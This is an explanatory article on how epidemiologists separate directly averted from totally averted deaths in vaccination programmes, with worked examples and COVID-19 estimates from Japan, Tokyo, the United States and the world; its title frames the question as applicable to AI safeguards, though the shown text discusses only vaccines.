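# Directly Averted and Total Averted Harm: Can the Vaccine Distinction Be Used to Count What an AI Safeguard Prevents?

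## What is the difference between harm averted directly and harm averted in total?

Epidemiologists count what a vaccination programme prevented in two ways. Directly averted outcomes are the infections, hospital stays and deaths that the vaccine prevented among the people who took it, given how much disease was still circulating. Total averted outcomes are the difference between what happened in the whole population and what would have happened if nobody had been vaccinated. The two counts differ because vaccination also changes the risk to unvaccinated people, who have fewer chances to catch the disease when fewer people are infected. An AI safeguard is a measure, such as a misuse filter or an age restriction, that aims to reduce harm from an AI system. It may also change what happens to people it does not cover, and then the amount of harm it prevented is ambiguous in the same way.

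"How many deaths did this vaccine prevent?" sounds like a question with one answer. Take a town of 10,000 people, 7,000 of whom take a vaccine just before an epidemic. By the end of it 2% of the vaccinated and 10% of the unvaccinated have died. Without any vaccine the disease would have spread much further and killed 30% of everybody. (The numbers are invented and the disease is a dreadful one, but round figures make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

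One analyst compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the town as it is. The risk of death is 8 percentage points lower for the 7,000 vaccinated people than for their unvaccinated neighbours, so this analyst counts 7,000 × 8% = 560 deaths averted. Another analyst compares the town with what it would have been without the programme, when 3,000 people would have died. With the programme, 140 vaccinated and 300 unvaccinated people died, 440 in all, so this analyst counts 2,560 deaths averted.

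Both analysts are correct, but they compare what happened with different counterfactuals, or situations that did not happen. The first analyst calculated how much worse vaccinated people would have fared without their own dose if everyone else had still received theirs. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the impact on vaccinated individuals "holding vaccination coverage fixed", where coverage is the share of the population that has had the vaccine. The second analyst calculated what would have happened if coverage had been zero instead of 70%.

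### Potential outcomes and interference

Statisticians usually make such comparisons precise with potential outcomes. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen to that person with the treatment, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. The effect of the treatment on the person is the difference between the two. Nobody can be both treated and untreated, so one of the two values is always missing. A randomised trial gets round this by comparing averages over many people.

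Two potential outcomes per person are enough only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this interference. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) gives the simplest case, in which a person would infect somebody else if unvaccinated but not if vaccinated, so the second person's health depends on whether the first is vaccinated.

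Interference can travel by more than one route. In Bhadra and Schweinberger's running example, a company shows some teenagers an advertisement for designer clothes. A teenager who sees it may forward it to a friend, so that the treatment itself spills over. Or the teenager may buy the clothes, and a friend who never saw the advertisement may admire them and buy some too. Bhadra and Schweinberger call this second route contagion, because it runs through the first teenager's outcome. Vaccines protect neighbours largely by contagion in this sense, because a vaccinated person who does not fall ill does not infect them. But a vaccine can also make those who do fall ill less infectious. VanderWeele and colleagues cite a study of whooping cough in Niakhar, Senegal, which estimated that reduction at 67% among household contacts, with a wide confidence interval of 29% to 86%.

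Once interference is allowed, each person in the town has a potential outcome for every possible way of distributing vaccine among 10,000 people. That makes 2 to the power of 10,000 potential outcomes per person, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, point out that there is then no "single obvious average effect" to estimate, because the vaccine's effect on a person is defined only given what everybody else has received. *A review of spatial causal inference methods for environmental and epidemiological applications* (2020) draws the same conclusion about pollution and other spatial treatments: "there is not a single direct effect". Researchers therefore have to choose an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, before anyone can judge how well the study measured it.

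### The four effects and their formulas

Most vaccine researchers start from a choice made in a 2008 paper by the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran. They imagined a two-stage trial with many groups of people, far enough apart that infection does not pass between them. A first lottery assigns each group a coverage, the share of its members to be vaccinated, say 30% or 50%. A second lottery, inside each group, picks the individuals who get the vaccine. The vaccine could be distributed within a group in a huge number of ways, but averaging over the second lottery gives a risk that depends only on a person's own vaccination status and the coverage in their group.

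R₀(α) is the average risk of an unvaccinated person at coverage α, R₁(α) is the average risk of a vaccinated person, and R(α) is the average risk over everybody. The lower coverage is α and the higher one is α′. Hudgens and Halloran's four effects are listed below with the signs used by Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, so that a positive number means prevented harm.

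| Effect | Formula | Comparison | In the town (α = 0, α′ = 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | R₀(α′) − R₁(α′) | Unvaccinated and vaccinated people at the same coverage | 10% − 2% = 8 points |
| Indirect | R₀(α) − R₀(α′) | Unvaccinated people at two coverages | 30% − 10% = 20 points |
| Total | R₀(α) − R₁(α′) | Unvaccinated people at the lower coverage, vaccinated people at the higher | 30% − 2% = 28 points |
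| Overall | R(α) − R(α′) | Everybody at two coverages | 30% − 4.4% = 25.6 points |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, here 8 + 20 = 28. VanderWeele and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their formulas give negative values for a vaccine that works. The sign is worth checking before comparing two papers.

The names are easy to confuse. The "total effect" applies to one person who goes from being unvaccinated in a town without a programme to being vaccinated in a town with one, not to the town as a whole. Multiplying it by the population gives 2,800 deaths, which is too many because 3,000 of the inhabitants never had the vaccine. Total averted outcomes come from the *overall* effect, with the lower coverage α set to zero: N × [R(0) − R(α′)], where N is the size of the population. Here that is 10,000 × 25.6% = 2,560. Jia and colleagues call this number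 "overall impact" and the 560 "direct impact".

They also warn that the direct and overall effects have different denominators. The 8 points apply to 7,000 people and the 25.6 points to 10,000, so the direct share of what the programme prevented is 560 out of 2,560, or 22%, rather than the 31% obtained by dividing 8 by 25.6.

The other 2,000 averted deaths consist of 600 among the unvaccinated (3,000 people at 20 points each) and 1,400 among the vaccinated, who also gained from living in a town with less disease. The risk to the vaccinated fell by 28 points in all, and the direct effect accounts for 8 of those. Some researchers define "direct" differently. Scutt, Cross and Waxman (2022), in *Theoretically quantifying the direct and indirect benefits of vaccination against SARS-CoV-2*, distinguish a direct level, the vaccinated individuals, from an indirect level, the wider population. Sorting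 the same averted deaths purely by who benefited would put 1,960 among the vaccinated and 600 among the unvaccinated, so the "direct" share would be 77% under this definition.

Hu and colleagues repeat a technical objection that earlier critics made to the 2008 definition of the direct effect. Suppose a trial has ten participants and vaccinates exactly five. A vaccinated participant then has four vaccinated companions out of nine, and an unvaccinated one has five. Comparing the two mixes the effect of a person's own dose with a small difference in how many companions are vaccinated, so it can show an effect even when the dose does nothing for the person who gets it. Hu and colleagues avoid this by changing one person's treatment and keeping everyone else's the same. In a town of 10,000 the difference is one companion in 9,999, and Jia and colleagues note that the two definitions agree in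 large groups.

### Where the definitions came from

The idea is older than the formulas. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, traces it to Sir Ronald Ross, who in 1916 published what he called a theory of happenings. Ross divided events into two classes. In one, how often the event occurs does not depend on how many people it has already struck. In the other it does, and infections are the standard case of these "dependent happenings". In modern notation a susceptible person's rate of infection at time t is

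λ(t) = c(t) × p × P(t),

where c is the number of contacts per unit of time, p the chance that a contact with an infected person passes the infection on, and P the share of the population that is infected. A dose of vaccine lowers p for the person who gets it. A programme lowers P for everyone.

Greenwood and Yule noted, a year before Ross, that a fair test of a vaccine needs equal exposure to infection in the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. This condition is nearly sufficient for deciding whether a vaccine works. *Direct and indirect effects in vaccine efficacy and effectiveness*, a later paper in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, argues that a definition of the direct effect must also refer to a *specific* amount of exposure, not just an equal one. Comparing two groups with equally heavy exposure can give a different answer from comparing two groups with equally light exposure, even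 though both comparisons meet Greenwood and Yule's condition.

Claudio Struchiner, Halloran and their co-workers defined the four kinds of effect in 1990 and 1991 using two populations, A, where some people are vaccinated, and B, where nobody is. Halloran (2023) still presents the effects with a diagram of these populations. Design I compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people within A to measure the direct effect. Design IIa compares unvaccinated people in A with those in B to measure the indirect effect. Design IIb compares vaccinated people in A with unvaccinated people in B to measure the direct and indirect effects together. Design III compares the whole of A with the whole of B. In 1995 Halloran and Struchiner redefined the effects as potential outcomes, but only for individuals. Michael Sobel's 2006 work on housing experiments, which averaged over all the ways of assigning a treatment,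 and then Hudgens and Halloran's two-stage trial made it possible to define the effects for a population.

Researchers had meanwhile looked for indirect effects without waiting for the theory. VanderWeele and colleagues recount that the United Kingdom began vaccinating against meningococcal C disease in November 1999 and reached about 75% of children and adolescents. Among the unvaccinated, confirmed cases fell by 67%, from 4.08 per 100,000 in 1998–99 to 1.36 in 2001–02. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, some of the drop could in principle be ordinary variation in the disease. Still, the drop is large enough to take seriously as a possible indirect effect, and a count of directly averted cases would include none of it.

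The last step, from effects to counts, is recent. Hudgens and Halloran defined effects as differences in risk, but governments and newspapers wanted the number of deaths averted. Many research groups published such numbers during the COVID-19 pandemic, although according to Jia and colleagues, nobody had formally defined the estimands behind them.

### The same total, with a different direct share

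The town's direct count of 560 rests on a risk difference of 8 points, which holds only at 70% coverage. There, the vaccine cuts a person's risk by 80%, from 10% to 2%. If it does the same at any level of infection, a single vaccinated person in the town without a programme would face a risk of 6%, compared with 30% for the unvaccinated. That difference is 24 points, which across the same 7,000 people gives 1,680 deaths directly averted. The total averted is still 2,560. For the same vaccine and epidemic, the direct share is therefore 22% if the risk difference is taken at actual coverage and 66% if it is taken at zero coverage.

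Ross's equation shows why. The gap in infection rates between an unvaccinated and a vaccinated person is c × P × (p₀ − p₁), with p₀ and p₁ their respective chances of infection per contact. It shrinks in step with P, the amount of infection around. A vaccine has less to do where there is less disease. (Keeping efficacy at exactly 80% is a simplification. A vaccine that cuts the *rate* of infection by 80% would turn a 30% risk over the whole epidemic into 6.9%, not 6%, and the zero-coverage count would be about 1,620.)

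The number of averted deaths credited to each cause depends on which cause is counted first. If the fall in infection is counted first, everybody's risk drops from 30% to 10%, which saves 2,000 of the 3,000 people who would have died. Giving 7,000 people individual protection then saves 560 more. If individual protection is counted first, it saves 1,680 people, and the fall in infection then saves another 880. Both orders leave 440 deaths. The 1,120 averted deaths credited to a different cause when the order changes are those of vaccinated people whom either cause alone would have saved. Evidence cannot assign them to one cause, because there is no fact about which cause prevented them.

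VanderWeele and colleagues reproduce an illustration by Hudgens and Halloran, a hypothetical two-stage trial built on real data about cholera vaccines, with two groups at 50% coverage and three at 30%. Per 1,000 people per year, the direct effect was 3.64 cases at 30% coverage and 1.30 at 50%, so the vaccine looked nearly three times as useful to the person taking it at the lower coverage. Raising coverage from 30% to 50% had an indirect effect of 2.81 cases among the unvaccinated, a total effect of 4.11 and an overall effect of 2.37.

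The estimates in this illustration are imprecise because there are so few groups. The indirect effect of 2.81 has an estimated variance of 3.08 (a standard error of about 1.75), so the data do not clearly rule out zero. The case counts also do not show a constant efficacy. Averaged over groups, vaccinated people had a risk about 62% lower than placebo recipients at 30% coverage, but only about 42% lower at 50% coverage. This difference may be due to chance, but it means that we cannot always calculate the direct effect at a new coverage level by assuming the same percentage reduction in risk, as the town example does.

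Both conventions are in use. The empirical COVID-19 studies that Jia and colleagues discuss use the risk difference at the actual coverage. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) instead simulated a world in which vaccines protected their recipients but did not affect transmission, which amounts to the zero-coverage convention. It attributed 15.5 million of 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection. The word "direct" therefore refers to different quantities in different papers, and readers have no reason to suspect this from the word alone.

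There are options besides zero and actual coverage. Hu and colleagues define the indirect effect differently, as the total effect of one person's treatment on everyone else. They prove that if an independent lottery decides each person's treatment, this indirect effect and the direct effect sum to the effect of raising everyone's chance of treatment by a tiny amount. The split therefore describes the effect of one more dose. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) obtains the same sum in a more general setting. In both settings, the direct and indirect effects depend on the policy that assigns treatment.

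Applying this to the town requires an assumption about how risk changes between zero and 70% coverage. Suppose the risk to unvaccinated people falls in a straight line from 30% to 10%, while efficacy stays at 80%. The first few doses then avert about 0.24 deaths each among their recipients and 0.29 among other people. By 70% coverage, those figures have fallen to 0.08 and 0.13. Over all 7,000 doses, this adds up to 1,120 deaths averted directly and 1,440 indirectly, a direct share of 44%. (The 1,120 matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.) An advantage of this version is that it counts every dose at the moment it is given. But it needs the whole curve of risk against coverage, which data from a single population can't provide, and a curve of a different shape would change the direct share again.

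### Why hold coverage fixed, and what that leaves out

Although the direct count depends heavily on the choice to hold coverage fixed, many studies make that choice, mostly because it lets them produce an estimate without observing what would have happened without vaccines. A country has one epidemic and one level of coverage at a time. Its registers can show death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and an analyst can quickly multiply the difference by the number of vaccinated people. For the total count, Jia and colleagues explain, researchers need at least two populations that do not infect each other, one at each level of coverage, or a model of transmission to stand in for the missing population. Two-stage trials can provide such populations, but they are rare because they are expensive and hard to justify.

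For some purposes, it is also right to hold coverage fixed. A person deciding whether to get vaccinated this week has practically no influence on coverage, so the relevant figure is the 8-point difference in risk between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the town as it stands. The 30% risk in a town without a programme is irrelevant to that decision. *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines* (Halloran, Struchiner and Longini, 1997) makes the choice of comparison population depend on the question of interest, and for this question the unvaccinated neighbours are the correct comparison.

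One person could go without a dose while coverage stayed the same, but 7,000 people could not, because taking the vaccine away from all of them would reduce coverage to zero. The figure of 560 is a sum of 7,000 separate thought experiments, each of which assumes that the other 6,999 people kept their dose. Jia and colleagues write that direct impact "is not a meaningful causal estimand by itself", since it uses the direct effect at one coverage level and ignores how that effect would change at the other. In their later paper, they do treat directly averted outcomes as a causal estimand in its own right, with coverage explicitly fixed. The two positions are compatible because the count is well defined but doesn't correspond to any policy. A minister who reads "560 deaths averted" as the number of deaths that cancelling the programme would cause is wrong by a factor of more than four.

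The number of directly averted deaths can also fall as a programme improves. Suppose the town raises coverage to 90% and the disease dies out before it kills anyone. The programme has now averted all 3,000 deaths, but the risk of death is zero for both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated, so the number of directly averted deaths is zero. At 100% coverage, there are no unvaccinated people to compare with, so the direct effect is undefined. Ranking programmes by directly averted deaths could therefore put the best one last.

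In all these cases the direct count is too low, so many studies present it as a minimum. It is a minimum only if the indirect effect also averts harm, which a study at a single level of coverage does not show. Sobel's housing example, the Moving to Opportunity experiment, shows how misleading the comparison can be when the indirect effect is harmful. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development offered randomly chosen families in poor neighbourhoods of five cities help with moving out. When a family leaves, its neighbours may lose some social support. Sobel showed that the usual comparison of families with and without vouchers measures the effect of the voucher on those who got it *minus* the effect of the departures on those who did not. If moving set the families with vouchers back by one unit and losing neighbours set the others back by three, the programme would have harmed everyone,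 but the comparison would show a benefit of two units.

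## How far apart have the two counts been in real vaccination programmes?

In three analyses of COVID-19 vaccination that report both counts, the direct share of averted harm ranges from about 5% to about 79%. The low figure comes from Japan in 2021, and the high one comes from a model of almost the whole world over nearly the same months. The gap is partly due to a real difference between the epidemics and partly due to the two conventions for "direct" described above. The totals also depend heavily on what people would have done without a vaccine.

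### Japan in 2021

Japan began vaccinating in February 2021 and had reached 75% of its population by the end of November. About 10,000 people died of COVID-19 in that period. Kayano, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the COVID-19 vaccination program in Japan, 2021*, estimated that 364,000 would have died without vaccines. By this estimate, the programme averted about 354,000 deaths, or 97.2% of those expected without it.

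The estimate of directly averted deaths comes from an earlier paper by the same team. *Number of averted COVID-19 cases and deaths attributable to reduced risk* (Kayano, Sasanami and colleagues, 2022) multiplied the number of people with at least one dose by that day's difference in risk between the unvaccinated and the vaccinated, for each day of the programme and each age group and sex. The products add up to 18,622 averted deaths (95% confidence interval 6,522 to 33,762). That accounts for 5.1 of the 97.2 percentage points, and the 2023 analysis attributes the other 92.1 to indirect effects.

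In the 2022 paper, the same 18,622 deaths appear as a 67% reduction. Both percentages are right. The 67% is a share of about 28,000 deaths, roughly the number that occurred plus the number directly averted, whereas the 5.1% is a share of 364,000.

The figure of 364,000 comes from a renewal model, which calculates each day's new infections from those of earlier days:

i_a(t) = Σ_b Σ_τ R_ab(t) × i_b(t − τ) × g(τ)

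Here i_a(t) is the number of people in age group a who catch the virus on day t. The term g(τ) is the probability that τ days pass between one person's infection and that of somebody they infect, with an average of 4.8 days. R_ab(t) is the reproduction number, the average number of people in group a whom one infected person in group b goes on to infect. Kayano and colleagues broke it into factors:

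R_ab(t) = [1 − v_a(t) − w_a(t)] × K_ab × p × h(t) × d(t) × c(t)

The term in brackets is the share of group a that can still catch the virus, after subtracting v, the share immune through vaccination, and w, the share already infected. K describes how readily each age group infects every other. The factor h follows Google's data on how much people moved around, d adjusts for the more contagious Delta variant, and c adjusts for public holidays. The factor p scales the whole product.

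The researchers estimated how many people caught the virus each day by dating confirmed cases back to the day of infection and multiplying by four, assuming that testing found a quarter of infections. They then calculated v from vaccination records and published estimates of how protection fades, and fitted the unknown parameters to the estimated infections. To simulate Japan without vaccines, they removed v and ran the model from the same starting infections. The reproduction number in this run is the "counterfactual reproduction number" in the paper's full title. They then multiplied the simulated infections in each age group by an unvaccinated person's risk of dying.

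Taking v out has a large effect because infections compound. Suppose vaccination lowers the reproduction number from 1.3 to 0.9. After ten rounds of infection, or about seven weeks, 100 infections per round would fall to 35 with the vaccine and rise to almost 1,400 without it. Cutting the reproduction number by less than a third therefore produces a fortyfold difference in infections by the tenth round. Timing matters for the same reason. Kayano and colleagues estimate that if the programme had peaked two weeks later, infections would have risen from 4.7 million to 10.2 million and deaths would have risen by half. Without any vaccine, 63.3 million people, about half the country, would have caught the virus.

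The direct count leaves out this compounding because it uses the risks that people actually faced. Let q be the proportion by which personal protection alone cuts deaths at a given level of infection. In the invented town, 70% coverage and 80% efficacy make q 0.56. If D people died, the direct count at actual coverage is D × q/(1 − q), which is 560 for the town's 440 deaths. In Japan q was about 0.67, so the programme directly averted about two deaths for each one that occurred. With some 10,000 deaths, the direct count had to be near 20,000, whether the programme had prevented an epidemic of 50,000 deaths or 500,000. Italy has about half as many people as Japan but had far more infection, and Kayano and colleagues note that researchers had credited vaccination there with averting 22,000 deaths by September 2021.

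The total is much less certain than its published confidence interval of 363,000 to 366,000 would lead a reader to think. That interval covers only the statistical error in fitting the model. The assumption about testing matters far more, as the three versions that Kayano and colleagues ran make clear. (The last two columns are calculated from their figures.)

| Share of infections that testing found | Infections without vaccines | Deaths without vaccines | Deaths per 1,000 infections | Direct share of averted deaths |
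|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.0 million | 860,000 | 11.9 | 2% |
| 25% | 63.3 million | 364,000 | 5.7 | 5% |
| 12.5% | 71.5 million | 213,000 | 3.0 | 9% |

The simulated epidemic infects at least half the country in every version, so the number of simulated infections changes little. The number of real deaths is the same in every version. If testing found a larger share of infections, fewer people had caught the virus, so the same number of deaths implies a higher risk of death per infection. The model then applies that higher risk to some 70 million people. A *Correction* by Kayano, Ko and colleagues (2025) later fixed a figure caption and the limits of a sum in one equation, but changed none of these estimates.

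### Tokyo, the world and the two conventions

Members of the same group found a much larger direct share in Tokyo during the Omicron wave of January to May 2022. Kayano and Nishiura (2023), in *Assessing the COVID-19 vaccination program*, estimated that vaccination averted 8.5 million infections, 2.6 million of them (30%) directly. As before, they calculated the direct part from observed differences in risk, this time multiplied by four to allow for undetected infections, and estimated the total with a renewal model.

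They also simulated Tokyo without booster doses and estimated that the boosters averted 9.0 million infections, 0.6 million of them directly. Losing only the boosters should do less damage than losing every dose, yet this estimate is higher than the main one. The 9.0 million should therefore not be read as the upper end of a range. The model may be off by half a million infections or more, even though the published interval for the main estimate is only 8.4 to 8.6 million.

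Personal protection averted about half an infection for each one that occurred in both places (0.48 in Japan in 2021 and 0.55 in Tokyo). But in total, Japan's programme averted more than twelve infections for each one that occurred, and Tokyo's fewer than two. About 4.6 million infections occurred in Tokyo in those five months, in a population of some 14 million, which left far fewer for the vaccine to prevent. A programme can therefore have a high direct share because much of the epidemic happened despite it.

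Watson and colleagues estimated that 31.4 million people worldwide would have died in the first year of vaccination if there had been no vaccines. They counted 15.5 million of the 19.8 million averted deaths as directly averted. That count uses the risks at zero coverage, whereas both Japanese counts use the risks at the coverage actually reached.

Multiplying D₀, the number of deaths or infections without vaccines, by the proportion q gives a rough direct count at zero coverage. For Japan this is about 244,000 deaths instead of 18,622.

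| Programme | Total averted | Direct share at actual coverage | Direct share at zero coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2021 | 354,000 deaths | 5% (from published counts) | 69% (converted) |
| Tokyo, early 2022 | 8.5 million infections | 30% (from published counts) | 55% (converted) |
| World, December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 million deaths | 57% (converted) | 79% (published) |

The published shares for Japan and the world are 74 percentage points apart, and how much of that gap comes from the convention depends on which convention is applied to both. If both shares are calculated at zero coverage, the gap shrinks to 10 points, so the convention explains most of the original gap. If both are calculated at actual coverage, the gap is still 52 points, so the convention explains less than a third. Those 52 points reflect how much of each epidemic took place. About 3% of the deaths expected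 without vaccines still occurred in Japan, compared with 37% worldwide.

The conversions assume that q would have been the same in a larger epidemic, although an earlier wave would have come when fewer people were vaccinated. They also treat the world as one population, even though coverage in December 2021 ranged from under 4% in low-income countries to 69% in high-income ones. The converted figures could easily be off by ten points, but that would not eliminate the gap at actual coverage.

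### What people would have done without a vaccine

Nobody observed the world without vaccines, so modellers have to assume how people in it would have behaved. Watson and colleagues gave each country the same trend in underlying transmission as it really had. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) reuse these estimates to value the vaccines in money in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*. They explain that this assumption leaves restrictions, behaviour and the arrival of new variants unchanged. Kayano and colleagues also describe no change to mobility in their simulation of Japan, so people in it appear to go out as often as they really did.

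Vaccines changed behaviour, but the simulation without vaccines leaves this out. Watson and colleagues found the largest benefits in countries that vaccinated widely and then relaxed their restrictions, and the simulation has those countries relaxing just as much with nobody vaccinated. They knew this, but kept behaviour the same because they saw no good way to predict how governments and the public would have responded.

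Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, let behaviour respond instead. In their model of the United States, each variant of the virus spreads at the rate

β(t) = β̄ × exp(−κ × x(t) + ψ(t)),

where β̄ is how fast the variant would spread if nobody took precautions, x(t) is the current number of deaths per day, ψ(t) adjusts for the season, and κ is the strength of the public's response. Each additional daily death lowers transmission by the same percentage. The equation does not separate government orders from private caution.

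This response pulls the reproduction number back towards one, because people become more careful when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall. Cumulative deaths then grow in roughly a straight line rather than exponentially, which Atkeson and Kissler regard as one of the most striking features of the American data.

A simpler version of the model, without seasons or the gradual build-up of immunity, shows how this affects the count. Suppose that, without precautions, each infected person would infect 3 others in an unvaccinated population and 1.5 in a vaccinated one. With vaccines, deaths settle at the level where caution cuts transmission by a third, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If the vaccines are removed and behaviour stays the same, the reproduction number becomes 3 × 2/3 = 2, and infections double each round until the virus runs short of people to infect. If behaviour responds, deaths rise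 only until caution has cut transmission by two-thirds, which by the formula takes 2.7 times as many deaths per day as with vaccines. The vaccine therefore prevents runaway growth in infections under the first assumption and cuts a steady death rate by 63% under the second.

In the full model, removing vaccines raises American deaths over the four years to February 2024 from 1.18 million to 1.98 million, so vaccines saved just under 800,000 lives. *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on U.S. Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson, 2023) used an earlier version of the model and estimated 748,600 lives saved for the period to June 2023. Both calculations hold fixed how strongly behaviour responds to deaths, while letting behaviour itself vary.

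Atkeson and Kissler credit the 800,000 to behaviour and vaccines together, because the vaccines would have come too late without the caution that preceded them. Blood surveys indicate that only 11.5% of Americans had caught the virus by December 2020. In a simulation with vaccines but no behavioural response, most people catch it by the late summer of 2020 and 3.35 million die. Atkeson and Kissler reject subtracting the real toll from this figure, which would give over 2 million lives saved, because the simulated epidemic peaks at more than 60,000 deaths a day and people would surely have reacted to that without being told to.

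Their objection also applies to the Japanese total. Japan spent much of 2021 under states of emergency, in a period when about 10,000 people died. It is hard to believe the public would have moved about as much as it did if 36 times as many people had been dying. The 364,000 figure is therefore a poor forecast of what would have happened, even though the model correctly calculated it on the assumption that behaviour would not change.

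The gap between the two counts also depends on how long a period the study covers. Atkeson and Kissler check their result with a short calculation in which 68% of Americans were vaccinated before their first infection, the vaccine protected 75% of those, and an unprotected first infection in 2021 killed 0.5% of those infected. For a population of 332 million, that gives 847,000 lives saved. The calculation includes no indirect effect, because they assume that everyone in the vaccinated group would eventually have caught the virus. In their full model without vaccines, close to 95% of Americans have caught it by the end of the first Omicron wave in early 2022, and from then on deaths are nearly the same with or without vaccines.

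The simulation of Japan stops on 30 November 2021, a few weeks before Omicron began to spread there. It therefore counts an infection as averted even if the programme only postponed it from August 2021 to the following spring. Postponement still helped a great deal, because by spring people had been able to get vaccinated and the new variant was less deadly. But a longer study would have found fewer averted infections and, probably, a larger direct share.

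The American estimate also has weaknesses. Atkeson and Kissler call their equation for behaviour ad hoc, and they chose its parameters to match the waves of deaths without formally estimating them. To reproduce the winter of 2020–21, they had to cut κ to 35% of its original value, which they describe as fatigue. They also cite researchers who think people may have relaxed because a vaccine was coming. If so, people would have stayed more careful without a vaccine coming, fewer would have died, and the estimate of 800,000 is too high.

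Freezing behaviour can still be justified. Benjamin and colleagues argue that vaccines reduced the loss of health that came with any given level of economic activity. Without vaccines, a country could have held its deaths down only by isolating people further. In the stripped-down example above, people would have had to halve transmission again through caution alone, and a count of deaths leaves out the harm of that extra isolation. Freezing behaviour expresses the whole benefit in lives, as the number of people who would have died without vaccines if everyone had still lived as they really did. That number is legitimate, but most readers take "deaths averted" to mean how many more people would have died, and a model in which people change their behaviour is better for estimating that, even with a crude equation.

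### Why global totals differ eightfold

In July 2025, John Ioannidis, Stefania Boccia and their co-workers published a much lower global estimate in *JAMA Health Forum* of 2.5 million deaths averted between 2020 and 2024. Their sensitivity analyses ranged from 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. Watson and colleagues' estimate of 19.8 million is about eight times as high and covers only the first year. The difference is even larger per dose, with one death averted for every 5,400 doses in the new study (HealthDay, 2025) and one for every 280 by Watson and colleagues' figures. In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis describes the earlier estimates as "based on 2021 speculations".

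Some disagreements in this field come from different uses of the word "impact". *What we talk about when we talk about COVID-19 vaccination campaign impact* (Hastenreiter Filho, Peres and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies that claimed to measure impact. Some compared the real population with a simulated one without vaccines, while others, including one from Israel, counted only direct effects. Benjamin and colleagues explain that most other global studies use static models, which cannot represent the spread of infection, and that they count reported COVID-19 deaths. Watson and colleagues' main estimate instead uses excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in normal years. One study based on reported cases estimated 4.1 million averted deaths.

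Neither difference is large enough to bring 19.8 million down to 2.5 million. Without indirect effects, Watson and colleagues' estimate would still be 15.5 million directly averted deaths, or about 11 million after adjusting for actual coverage. Using reported deaths lowers their total only to 14.4 million, although it cuts the estimate for the poorest countries from 180,000 to 20,000. The longer period in the 2025 study should have raised its total. By elimination, most of the gap must come from the quantities that any such estimate multiplies together: how many people would have caught the virus without protection, how likely they were to die of it, and how far the vaccine reduced that risk. Watson and colleagues' model assumes that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, which inflates the first quantity, especially in rich countries that reopened early.

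The American result offers a rough check on the lower figure. If vaccines saved 800,000 people in the United States and only 2.5 million worldwide, a country with 4% of the world's population received almost a third of the benefit. Its share should be disproportionate, because the United States is older than most countries and vaccinated early, and HealthDay reports that about 90% of the people saved in the 2025 study were 60 or over. But a third still seems too much. As estimates of how many more people would have died without vaccines, 2.5 million is probably too low and 19.8 million is probably too high.

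## When is the direct count a safe minimum for the total?

When Jia and colleagues tested whether the direct count is a safe minimum for the total, it was one in an epidemic whose conditions never change, but it could exceed the total if the disease became more contagious or more deadly along the way. Many researchers estimate only the direct count and present it as a minimum, reasoning that vaccinated people pass on fewer infections, so whatever the count leaves out should be extra benefit. Jia and colleagues found this claim in studies of COVID-19 vaccination in Israel, Chile and Brazil, and in their own earlier work on the United States.

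### What the direct count leaves out

The test starts by sorting people into groups. Take one population at two levels of coverage, α and a higher α′, with a lottery deciding who gets the vaccine. Everyone then belongs to one of three groups. (R₀ and R₁ are again the average risks of unvaccinated and vaccinated people.)

| Group | Share of the population | What the higher coverage changes for them | Fall in risk |
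|---|---|---|---|
| Always vaccinated | α | Only the coverage around them | R₁(α) − R₁(α′) |
| Additionally vaccinated | α′ − α | Their own status and the coverage around them | R₀(α) − R₁(α′) |
| Never vaccinated | 1 − α′ | Only the coverage around them | R₀(α) − R₀(α′) |

Multiplying each group's fall in risk by the group's share and adding the results gives the overall effect. This result, the partition theorem of Jia and colleagues, is simple arithmetic and requires no assumptions about how the disease spreads.

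For the additionally vaccinated, the fall in risk is the total effect, which is the sum of the indirect effect on an unvaccinated person and the direct effect at the higher coverage. Now set α to zero, so that the comparison is with no vaccination at all. Nobody is always vaccinated any more. The never vaccinated get the indirect effect, and the additionally vaccinated get the same indirect effect plus the direct one. The indirect effect therefore applies to all N people:

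total averted = directly averted + N × [R₀(0) − R₀(α′)]

In the invented town of 10,000, this gives 560 + 10,000 × 20% = 2,560 deaths. The calculation multiplies the effect "on the unvaccinated" by the whole population because, without a programme, the 7,000 vaccinated people would have been unvaccinated too.

The direct count is a minimum for the total exactly when the indirect effect on the unvaccinated is zero or positive. In their later paper, Jia and colleagues prove the same condition for programmes that vaccinate people gradually. The condition does not depend on how well the vaccine works. If a programme raised the risk to unvaccinated people by one percentage point, the direct count for the town would exceed the total by 100 deaths.

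### Deaths that more vaccination would have prevented

Some studies instead estimate *avertible* outcomes, those that more vaccination could have prevented. They compare the actual coverage, α₁, with a higher coverage, α₂. The direct count is then the number of extra people vaccinated multiplied by the risk difference at α₁.

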